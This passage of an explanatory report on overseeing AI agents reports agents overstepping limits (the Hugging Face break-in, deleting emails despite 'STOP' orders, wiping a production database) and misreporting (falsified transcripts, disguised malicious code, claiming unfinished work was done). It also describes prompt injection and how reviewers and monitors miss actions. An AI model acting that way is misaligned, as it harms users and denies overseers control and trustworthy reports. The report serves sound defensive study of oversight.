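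If 1% of the 5,760 entries are bad, or about 58, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Reviewing 300 entries at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes. But if only one entry is bad, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including it. The user also has to recognise a bad entry when they see it.

Random sampling is therefore good at revealing frequent faults, such as an agent regularly skipping the second page of results, but not at finding a single wrong payment. For that, it makes more sense to read every action the agent can't undo. If these make up 0.8% of the log, the share Anthropic found among its customers' agents, there are 46 of them. Checking them at two minutes each takes about an hour and a half.

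This method's weakness is that it relies on someone to label the right actions as irreversible. It also needs the backward search, because the payment entry may look normal.

### Three researchers and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outside researchers reviewed the records. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

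About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Reading each message and file once, at ten seconds apiece, would take about 194 hours, or nearly 11 hours a day for six days for each of the three researchers. Many of the messages also made little sense without their context.

The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word). Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or 750,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need almost 68,000 hours to read them all, which is about 34 years of full-time work.

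METR had AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They searched all the transcripts 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. For each stretch of text, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up their context in the transcripts, and wrote a report. The researchers read the reports and parts of the transcripts themselves.

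This worked well for some questions. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned only ten results, few enough to check one by one, and some were false alarms. The whole analysis used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

### Checking whether the logs were complete

To find out how much of the activity its transcripts covered, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which each was written.

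On the second visit, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts. Of the sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace three of them. A later search by OpenAI found six. Either way, most of the activity was missing, and the researchers couldn't have learned this from the transcripts alone. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. On the third visit, the agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and probably identified the author of six more. METR concluded that its data covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

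The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened. The researchers estimated these times from moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, and tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours.

A complete log can still be inaccurate. Some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR's early search for deception missed this, but its researchers came across examples in follow-up work. They then searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 cases, in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small tests that were obvious once someone looked. METR found no sign of larger falsifications but couldn't rule them out.

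### Who checks the reviewer?

The analysis agents made mistakes of their own. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Summaries written by analysis agents could mislead without containing a false statement. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make the deception clear. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and worried that its own understanding of the incident might therefore be too charitable.

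About 5% of the agents in the incident were also built on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no evidence that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have detected a lie. Using a different developer's model would have removed that worry, but not the ordinary errors.

METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that nobody could have done the investigation by hand in the time available. Spot checks were difficult because both the transcripts and the agents' reports were hard to understand. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the 12 searches, the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of what the agents wrote.

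## Can pausing work for agents that run for hours or in large numbers?

By the time someone reviews a log, the agent has already acted. A pause can come earlier, but it usually only keeps the agent from starting its next action, and anything it has already started may continue.

Suppose an agent is switching a user's car insurance when the user walks away and the agent pauses.

| What is under way | Example | Effect of the pause |
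|---|---|---|
| The next action | Opening another insurer's website | The agent doesn't take it |
| A command already running | Downloading five years of policy documents | The command may run to the end |
| A message already sent | An email cancelling the old policy | None, because the insurer has it |
| A half-finished transaction | The old policy cancelled, the new one not yet bought | It stays half finished |
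| A second agent | Filling in a claim form in another session | None, unless the pause covers that agent too |

Pausing an agent that is switching a user's insurance is safe while it collects quotes, since the user loses only time. If it pauses after cancelling the old policy but before buying a new one, the user is uninsured until they come back, which is worse than either finishing the switch or never starting it. The agent could reduce this danger by buying the new policy first. A badly timed pause would then cost the user much less, because they would only be paying for two policies at once.

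### What happens to a command already running

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people control through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. If a user sends an ordinary message during a run, OpenClaw by default "steers" the agent by adding the message to the conversation before the model's next decision. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue* documentation, this doesn't interrupt a tool call that is already running.

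The model may also have requested several calls at once. If they run one after another, a new message can make OpenClaw skip those that haven't started, but if they run in parallel, they all go ahead, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. So a user who writes "wait" while the agent is deleting five folders might save four or none, depending on how the model grouped the deletions.

Users can instead choose the "interrupt" setting, where a new message aborts the run. They can also send a stop command. To stop a whole session, OpenClaw cancels the waiting requests before it aborts the active ones, because otherwise ending an active request could let the next one begin.

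Even an abort may leave background processes that the agent started still running. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to end these with a separate command. Disconnecting isn't a reliable way to stop a run either because, unlike with pause on absence, a run that OpenClaw has accepted can continue after the user's app loses its connection.

The word "stop" also means different things in different products. In Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, "/stop" ends all running background processes, according to the developer's *Slash Commands Reference*. Someone who moves between the two agents could easily stop the wrong thing.

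### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without her approval.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

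The evidence for this is Yue's own account and screenshot, and later reports appear to rest on them, so they don't independently confirm it. They also disagree about the damage:

- AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the case as one in which the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails.
- OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, in a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated.
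- The researcher Kate Crawford told a technology conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, as reported by Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

The screenshot fits the lower estimates better than the last one. One command was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep, which would have spared part of the inbox. Email services also often let people restore messages from the trash. The screenshot indicates that the agent kept issuing commands for at least two minutes after Yue first told it not to.

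Yue blamed compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. She said the size of her inbox triggered it, and the agent lost her original instruction in the process. According to Ahmed, she called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake".

Compaction could explain why the agent began deleting without asking, but it doesn't explain why three new orders had no effect. They may have been waiting in a queue while the run continued, or the model may have received them and carried on. A command in the screenshot includes the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", so a single command may also have been deleting many emails. If so, a message that had to wait for that command to finish would have come too late.

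In terms of the earlier formula, Yue was present and attentive, and she recognised the error within about a minute. The failure was in timely action. Pause on absence wouldn't have helped her at that point, because typing messages to an agent is about the strongest presence signal a person can give.

### Enforced and requested stops

Yue's instruction to wait for her approval was a request, written in the conversation, that worked only as long as the model still had it and followed it. Software outside the model carries out an enforced stop, whatever the model would have done next. Watch mode was an enforced stop, since OpenAI described it as automatically pausing execution.

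OpenClaw (2026) soon published a test release, version 2026.2.24-beta.1, that treats "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as commands to abort. It also accepts capitals and punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The release notes don't mention Yue, but the wording makes a connection likely. The current list of abort commands also includes "Stop don't do anything", so the software should now treat all three of her orders as commands.

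A phrase on the list works only if it is the whole message. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so OpenClaw would presumably pass it to the model as a request. Strict matching prevents an accidental abort when a user writes "find a bakery where I can stop on the way home". But a person in a hurry may not remember which phrases count, and a stop button avoids that problem.

Enforcing limits before the run works even better. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, the agent couldn't have deleted any email even after losing her instruction.

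One advantage of a requested stop is that the agent can choose a sensible place to end. An agent that has just cancelled an insurance policy could buy the replacement before it stops, while an enforced stop might cut it off between the two steps. A developer could combine the two kinds of stop by asking the agent to wind up its work and halting it by force if it hasn't done so within, say, 30 seconds. Even 30 seconds is too long for an agent emptying an inbox, so the user would also need a way to stop it immediately.

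### How long does the work take?

Pausing whenever the user is away also makes runs take longer. If the user is present for a fraction p of the time, a run that needs W hours of work takes W ÷ p hours. For example, an eight-hour run takes 20 hours if the user is present 40% of the time (8 ÷ 0.4).

That assumes the user is present 40% of the time around the clock. If they are instead at the computer for 40% of an eight-hour working day and never outside it, the agent gets 3.2 hours of work done each day. If it starts at nine on Monday morning, it finishes at about one on Wednesday afternoon, whereas an unattended agent would have finished by five on Monday.

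The delay is smaller if only part of the run needs supervision. If that part is a share s, the total is

**W × ((1 − s) + s ÷ p)**

With ChatGPT agent, s depended on when the agent first opened a sensitive page, because watch mode then stayed on until the end of the run. The table applies three versions of the rule to an eight-hour run with the user present 40% of the time.

| When supervision applies | Supervised work | Total time |
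|---|---|---|
| From minute 10 to the end | 7 hours 50 minutes | 19 hours 45 minutes |
| Only during 20 minutes in the mailbox | 20 minutes | 8 hours 30 minutes |
| Only in the last 10 minutes, when the agent opens email | 10 minutes | 8 hours 15 minutes |

ChatGPT agent's tasks were usually much shorter than this, but even a 30-minute task would have taken 72 minutes if the agent had opened the mailbox after two minutes. Under OpenAI's rule, an agent could avoid most of the delay by leaving email until last, unless the task depended on what the emails contained.

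OpenAI said at the launch of ChatGPT agent that it might revisit the rule as it improved other safeguards and learned from use. It hasn't published how much delay the rule caused.

### Coming back to a paused task

The calculation leaves out the time a returning user needs before they can supervise again. Pu and colleagues, summarising research on interruptions, describe this delay, called resumption lag, as the main drawback of leaving a task. Switching tasks takes mental effort even when people choose to do it.

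Suppose the user is at the computer for 15 minutes at a time and needs the first two minutes to work out what the agent has done so far. If the agent waits during those two minutes, it works for only 13 minutes of each stretch, and the eight-hour run takes about 23 hours instead of 20. A user who clicks "Monitor task" right away avoids the three-hour delay, but supervises the agent without understanding what it is doing.

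The interviews by Pu and colleagues suggest that people often stay away longer than they mean to. Eleven of the 12 agent users switched to other work during waits, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The waits lasted up to several minutes, so the interviews don't show how much harder it is to return after a night's sleep.

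A paused agent can do no new harm, and the user can forget about it until they are ready. If the agent keeps working while the user does something else, the user has to keep it in mind because it may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment.

The agent also has to resume after a pause, and the web may have changed by then. A login may have expired, or a quoted price may no longer be available. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent sometimes had to re-establish the run even after a user had briefly taken over the browser to sign in.

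Resuming can also repeat an action. If an agent stops just after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay again when it resumes. When OpenClaw recovers from a stalled run, it gives the model the existing conversation record and tells it not to repeat completed actions, but this is again a request that the model may not follow. The agent's software would provide stronger protection if it checked the bank's list of payments before allowing another one.

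Restarting an agent doesn't necessarily end its task. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) made eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is convenient after a power cut, but unwelcome if the user restarted the computer to stop the agent. A run that a user cancels with the "interrupt" setting doesn't resume after a restart.

A pause is less disruptive if it falls between two pieces of work. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* recommends dividing a long programming job into milestones in a plan file, testing the work after each one and keeping the documentation up to date. OpenAI recommends this for organising long runs, but it would also give a returning user a short record to read and a tested version to continue from.

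### Scheduled runs and persistent mode

More and more agent work is designed to run without anyone present. ChatGPT agent already let users set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. If a repeating task opened a signed-in mailbox in the agent's browser while the user was asleep, watch mode would presumably have paused it until they woke up, but OpenAI doesn't explain how scheduled tasks and watch mode worked together. A task that read the same emails through a connected app might not have been paused, because OpenAI described watch mode only for the visual browser.

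When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for general office work, the tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the Claude app was open (Willison, 2026). Cowork ran any missed task once the computer woke up. As with Claude's browser, nobody had to be at the computer.

Replit, a service for building software, lets users queue several requests for its agent. According to Replit's *Message Queue*, the agent works through them automatically only while a project editor session is connected on a computer or phone. This limits how much work can start after a user disconnects and avoids stopping the agent halfway through a request, but it doesn't require anyone to look at the editor.

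OpenAI has gone further by testing an agent that would keep working until the user put it to sleep. In August 2026, WIRED found references to this "Persistent mode" in the public code of Codex, according to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*. A related feature called "Proactivity" would let the agent create follow-up tasks for itself. OpenAI confirmed that it was experimenting with the mode but said it had no plans to release it soon, according to Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026).

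A commentary on the code, *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, describes an "always on" agent that would do some work, note its goal and when to check next, and then sleep. It would wake every one to three minutes during active work, and less often when little was happening. At the active pace, it would wake 160 to 480 times in an eight-hour night, deciding each time whether to act.

According to the same commentary, the instructions for the mode say that persistence doesn't widen what the agent may do, and that the agent must ask before going further. If the rule exists only in those instructions, the agent could lose it, as Yue's agent lost a similar limit. Codex would need separate, enforced permissions to make the rule dependable. OpenAI may change the design before any release.

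Pausing whenever the user is absent would defeat the purpose of a mode for long-running work, which is sold on the user being able to leave. OpenAI promises that its *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* (2026) will teach customers when to delegate work and when human oversight is most valuable, which assumes that they will check on the agent at chosen moments instead of watching throughout.

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It is sometimes mistaken for how long agents run. An agent might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or spend all night failing at a ten-minute one. A longer horizon means people may be able to delegate bigger jobs, but it doesn't show how many hours someone would have to watch.

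### One user, many agents

Agents can also run side by side. In OpenClaw, one session can by default run up to eight ordinary sub-agents at once, and a group of another type can have up to 32. These software limits don't show how many agents people typically use.

When a user runs several agents, the developer has to decide what the user must be present for. Suppose five agents each have an hour of work to do in their own browser tabs. If each agent works only while its own tab is active, as under Atlas's rule, they have to take turns, and the five jobs take five hours, as long as they would with one agent.

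If any activity on the computer counts as presence for all five agents, they finish in an hour, but the user has to divide their attention between them. In the earlier example, a user who was always present and paid attention half the time caught 14% of errors. If that attention is split evenly, it falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per agent, and the share of errors caught drops to 2.8% (1 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7). A user who knew which agent was about to do something risky could catch more errors, but a presence signal doesn't provide that information.

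Stopping a group of agents is also harder. If an agent has given parts of its task to others, pausing only that agent can leave the others running or waiting for an answer that never comes. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the other agents could still have acted on what a paused agent had already posted on the shared message board.

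## What helps people oversee an agent without watching it constantly?

One person can't closely watch five agents, or one agent all night. Developers can instead limit the damage an agent can do, let users make some decisions before it starts, or have software check its actions. They can also try to make better use of the little attention a person can spare.

### Take away what the agent doesn't need

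OpenAI recommended that Atlas users let the agent browse logged out whenever a task didn't need their accounts. This rules out some prompt injection attacks altogether, such as OpenAI's example of an agent forwarding tax documents, because the agent can't open the user's mailbox. OpenAI also warned against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. A narrow request makes an attack harder but still possible. Atlas is no longer available, but the advice applies to any browser agent.

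A sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent works, similarly limits what the agent can do on a computer. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems and found that 16 let users set boundaries of this general kind, while 15 used approval requests.

Sandboxes can also make actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a tool for coding agents. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the next command in isolation, and gives a separate AI model a short report of what the command did. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

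Their example is the command "make clean && make". As with the setup script described earlier, its effects aren't clear from reading it. It normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but someone can define "clean" in a project so that it deletes the source code and its history.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks, each with a specific way to cause harm. The agent caused that harm in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On 102 tasks with destructive code hidden inside an ordinary tool, the rate was 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless versions of those tasks. The gaps are large, but the exact figures are uncertain because each system attempted each task only once and the researchers built the second test themselves.

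Like YoloFS, Caper can't take back anything that has left the sandbox, so it cuts off outgoing network access. That makes it a poor fit for an agent whose job is to send emails or book flights.

Access limits also tend to loosen. Wang and colleagues observe that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that no product they examined had a principled way to narrow them again. They cite a Replit agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 after an overly broad configuration gave it write access to live data during development work. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these permissions let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

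### Rules written before the run

An agent that books travel needs permission to spend money, but its user may want it to buy the flight and not an airport lounge pass. Users can try to set such limits beforehand with rules that allow some kinds of action, forbid others, and make the agent ask about the rest.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the August 2026 experiment described earlier, tested this with people without a professional software background. Of the 18 actions they supervised, 11 were part of the task and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. People who wrote rules set one for spending money, one for sending or publishing, one for deleting, and one for reading private information.

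| | Approved every action | A model referred some actions | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules cut the number of requests by about 40%, but people needed time to write them. Overall, rule-writers spent about 13 seconds less than people who approved every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. The saving might grow over weeks of use, since people write a rule once and it keeps reducing requests.

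The loss of protection is better established. After statistical adjustment, rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (interval 8 to 32 points). The gap with the model-review group was about 14 points and wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the rules group were recruited later and not randomly assigned, but the randomly assigned participants alone show a similar pattern.

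Overreach in this study wasn't always harmful. When the agent asked to phone the airport and confirm the flight, all 31 rule-writers who received the request approved it, and many travellers would welcome such a call. Excluding that request, rule-writers still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% among people who were asked to approve or reject every action.

The clearest missed opportunity was the rule for private information. Every action in the script involving private information was unnecessary, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, and on a real trip the agent might need to read a message. But "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes. People who wrote rules felt about as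 much in control as everyone else.

Even a firm rule depends on correctly identifying the actions it covers. In a separate test, a model sorted software tools into categories from their descriptions. A simulated "never" rule based on those categories failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered, and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. Rules that exist only as text for the agent are weaker still. Wang and colleagues point out that products commonly store rules this way, which leaves enforcement to the agent the rules are meant to restrain.

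### Software that reviews the agent

Automated reviewers can check an agent's actions without getting tired. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer called auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps. In Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit its own project without review. Before riskier steps, such as shell commands, a fast filter looks for anything suspicious, and a slower check examines whatever the filter flags. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

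When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer approach without involving the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

In its account of the design, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the complete reviewer. It measured misses on overeager actions, where an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed.

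| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action, which the user would know better than any reviewer.

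In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. Those commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to catch than an action that slightly exceeds a vague request. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, and it missed some of the actions that went too far. Auto mode was also one of the six systems that Wu and colleagues compared with Caper, so agents using it caused harm in at least 14.8% of the tasks in their larger test. Wu and colleagues had replaced its usual reviewing model with one from OpenAI, which may have changed the result.

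In Anthropic's most impressive result, from a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with no reviewer at all, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation.

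A reviewer that judges one action at a time can miss harm that results from a series of individually acceptable steps. After an internal model designed for very long runs took unwanted actions, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far and looks for signs that the agent is crossing a limit the user set (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether to continue.

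OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. OpenAI doesn't report a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out, so its low severity was partly luck.

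Claude Code has another automated reviewer, which checks whether a long job has met the goal the user set. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it can't open files or run commands and judges only what appears in the conversation. It can confirm that tests passed, because the results appear there. But if the goal is "finish the project", the agent can pass the check just by claiming to have finished.

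### How many alarms can a person answer?

In the overnight log described earlier, a false-alarm rate of 1% meant dozens of false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the same rate means 10,000 in a million harmless actions. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions, just before the end of that 5,760-entry log. Claude Code then ends the run if it is running without an interface for asking the user.

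*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to estimate how much it helps to refer only some actions to a person once approval fatigue sets in. The simulated person judges 25 requests perfectly and then becomes steadily less reliable. When all 125 actions are referred, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% are referred. No people took part, and the benefit follows from the assumed fatigue. Even the best setting sends the person most of the actions, because the test set is mostly hard cases.

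An alarm also has to pause work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a flag is only a notification unless it identifies the work that the alarm has paused. For example, a 3 am message that the agent "may be deleting important files" is of little use if the deletion continues until the user wakes up.

People may still approve what the reviewer flags. In the permissions experiment, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to its group, and people approved 46% of those requests. A reviewer that blocks by default, as auto mode does, depends less on the user's answer than one that pauses and lets the user decide.

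### What the reviewer misses

A person who looks only at alarms never sees the dangerous actions that the reviewer wrongly passed. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, the agent carries out those 17% even if the person handles every alarm perfectly. If the person approves 46% of the dangerous actions that are flagged, about 55% of all dangerous actions go ahead (1 − 0.83 × 0.54). The 55% estimate is only a rough illustration because it combines figures from two quite different tests.

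The arrangement can also make the reviewer look better than it is. The user sees the dangers it caught and the times it was too cautious, but a night when it missed a danger looks the same as a night when nothing happened. After 50 nights without an alert, the user may trust the reviewer more without having learned anything about what it misses.

The remedy is to inspect some of the runs that the reviewer didn't flag. This is dull because almost all of them will be fine. Suppose one run in 100 contains a dangerous action, and the reviewer misses 17% of these runs and raises no false alarms. Then about one unflagged run in 580 contains a missed danger. A user who inspects one unflagged run a week would take about 11 years, on average, to find the first. A company with thousands of runs could learn the reviewer's miss rate much faster and publish it for users who can't measure it themselves.

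### Planted errors, practice by hand and rotation

Airport security uses threat image projection, which adds a picture of a fictitious weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener then finds out whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see more targets than they would from real threats alone, and get feedback they would otherwise lack.

Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for agents. A company would plant known errors in an agent's work, and an overseer who missed them would take a break, change tasks or get more training. If an agent gets one of every 200 payments wrong and the company plants an error in one of every 20 payment requests, the share of requests containing an error rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%.

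The closest trial evidence comes from the baggage experiments, where the only remedy that worked was combining feedback with bursts of images containing many targets. It also produced more false alarms. With agents, Anthropic used planted commands only to measure how well people review, and didn't test whether repeated planting keeps them alert. The 36 programmers found more silent defects in their second round, which may have been due to feedback, practice or suspicion.

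People may mostly learn to catch the kinds of errors that are planted, so someone used to catching wrong amounts could still miss a forged account number. The tests also have to be harmless, because a test payment that could actually be sent would be worse than no test. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring overseers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge performance.

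Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, so that they keep their skills and still know what good work looks like. For example, someone who pays the bills by hand every third month will keep a rough idea of the usual amounts. The laboratory evidence is indirect. In the 1999 study mentioned earlier, people recovered better from a failure when they had been carrying out the actions themselves. Manual practice also takes time that the agent could have saved.

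Rotation means that people switch between tasks, or between working with the agent and without it. On long runs, several people can also share the oversight in shifts. The main argument for rotation is that people tire, and Mackworth's volunteers did better with shorter sessions and breaks. But a new person has to work out what the agent has already done, and in a household there is rarely someone else to take over.

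Mitchell and colleagues didn't test any of these three measures, but they give a good reason to try them: a schedule or a planted error doesn't depend on overseers noticing their own tiredness.

### Decide first, then look

People who see an agent's answer before forming their own tend to judge it too favorably. Cognitive forcing makes them think first, for example by having them record a decision before the software shows its recommendation.

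*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations of an AI system's advice in an experiment with 199 people. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with the cognitive forcing designs, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The designs were also less helpful for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the users who most need help.

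A developer who relies on satisfaction scores would probably remove the feature that works. Users can also defeat it by typing anything to get to the next page.

The experiment was about advice rather than agents that act, but its method could work for some approval requests. Before an agent shows an electricity bill, it could ask the user roughly how much they expect to pay. A user who has typed $90 is more likely to question a bill for $940. The question would be useless for a first payment to a new supplier, because the user would have no expectation of their own to compare with the bill.

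The order of information may also matter when people review an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that lists of an agent's requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. Those lists showed the agent's verdict before people had reached their own, and reversing that order might help. Sidecar, which kept users engaged by pointing out the agent's unstated choices, could similarly ask users what they wanted before showing what the agent chose.

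### Clearing an inbox overnight

Suppose a user wants an agent to clear 2,000 old emails overnight. The user will be asleep, so nobody can answer the agent's requests or press a stop button.

Most of the protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do. The agent gets permission to read, label and archive emails and to save drafts, but not to send or delete anything. If the email service can't separate these permissions, the agent's software has to block sending and deleting. The agent also has no web access, so an email with hidden instructions can't make it post the user's tax documents to an attacker's site. At worst, the instructions could make the agent misfile emails or insert unwanted text in a draft.

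The agent prepares for undo by putting a label with the night's date on everything it archives, so the user can return the whole batch to the inbox in one step.

The rules should not use "ask", because the agent's questions would wait until morning. Instead, the user allows the agent to archive newsletters and expired offers, but tells it to leave alone anything from the past week or from a person the user has written to. Software should enforce these exceptions, since it can check dates and addresses without interpreting the message.

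| Action | During the night | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | The agent goes ahead and adds the dated label | In the morning, whether to keep the batch archived |
| Answer an email | The agent saves a draft | Whether to send it, after checking the recipient and text |
| Delete an email | The agent labels it as a suggestion | Whether to delete it |
| Change a forwarding address or pay a bill | The software makes this impossible | Whether to do it by hand |

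An automated reviewer checks whether the agent is departing from the request and stops the run if it is. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, archiving 2,000 emails would produce about eight false alarms. The reviewer could instead skip any email that raises an alarm, leave it for the morning, and stop the whole run only after several alarms in a row.

Before starting the agent, the user writes down a few senders whose messages must stay in the inbox and guesses how many emails the agent will archive. In the morning, they compare both with the result before reading the agent's summary. If they guessed about 1,500 and the agent archived 1,950, they know to look more closely.

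The user can also test the agent by emailing themselves, from another address, a message that looks like a newsletter but contains a real appointment. If the agent archives it, the user learns that the agent can miss appointments in such messages, and can then see whether their usual check of the archive catches the mistake.

Next, the user opens 100 archived emails at random, which takes a little over eight minutes at five seconds each. If 3% of the batch is misfiled, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. But if only one of the 2,000 emails is misfiled, the sample will probably miss it, and an undo feature can't help with a mistake nobody notices. If the agent archives an old message about a deadline next Tuesday, the user can restore it at any time but may not think to look for it until the deadline has passed.

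After a month without trouble, the user may want to let the agent send its drafts too. But the agent couldn't send email during that month, so the lack of trouble is not evidence that it will send email to the right people.
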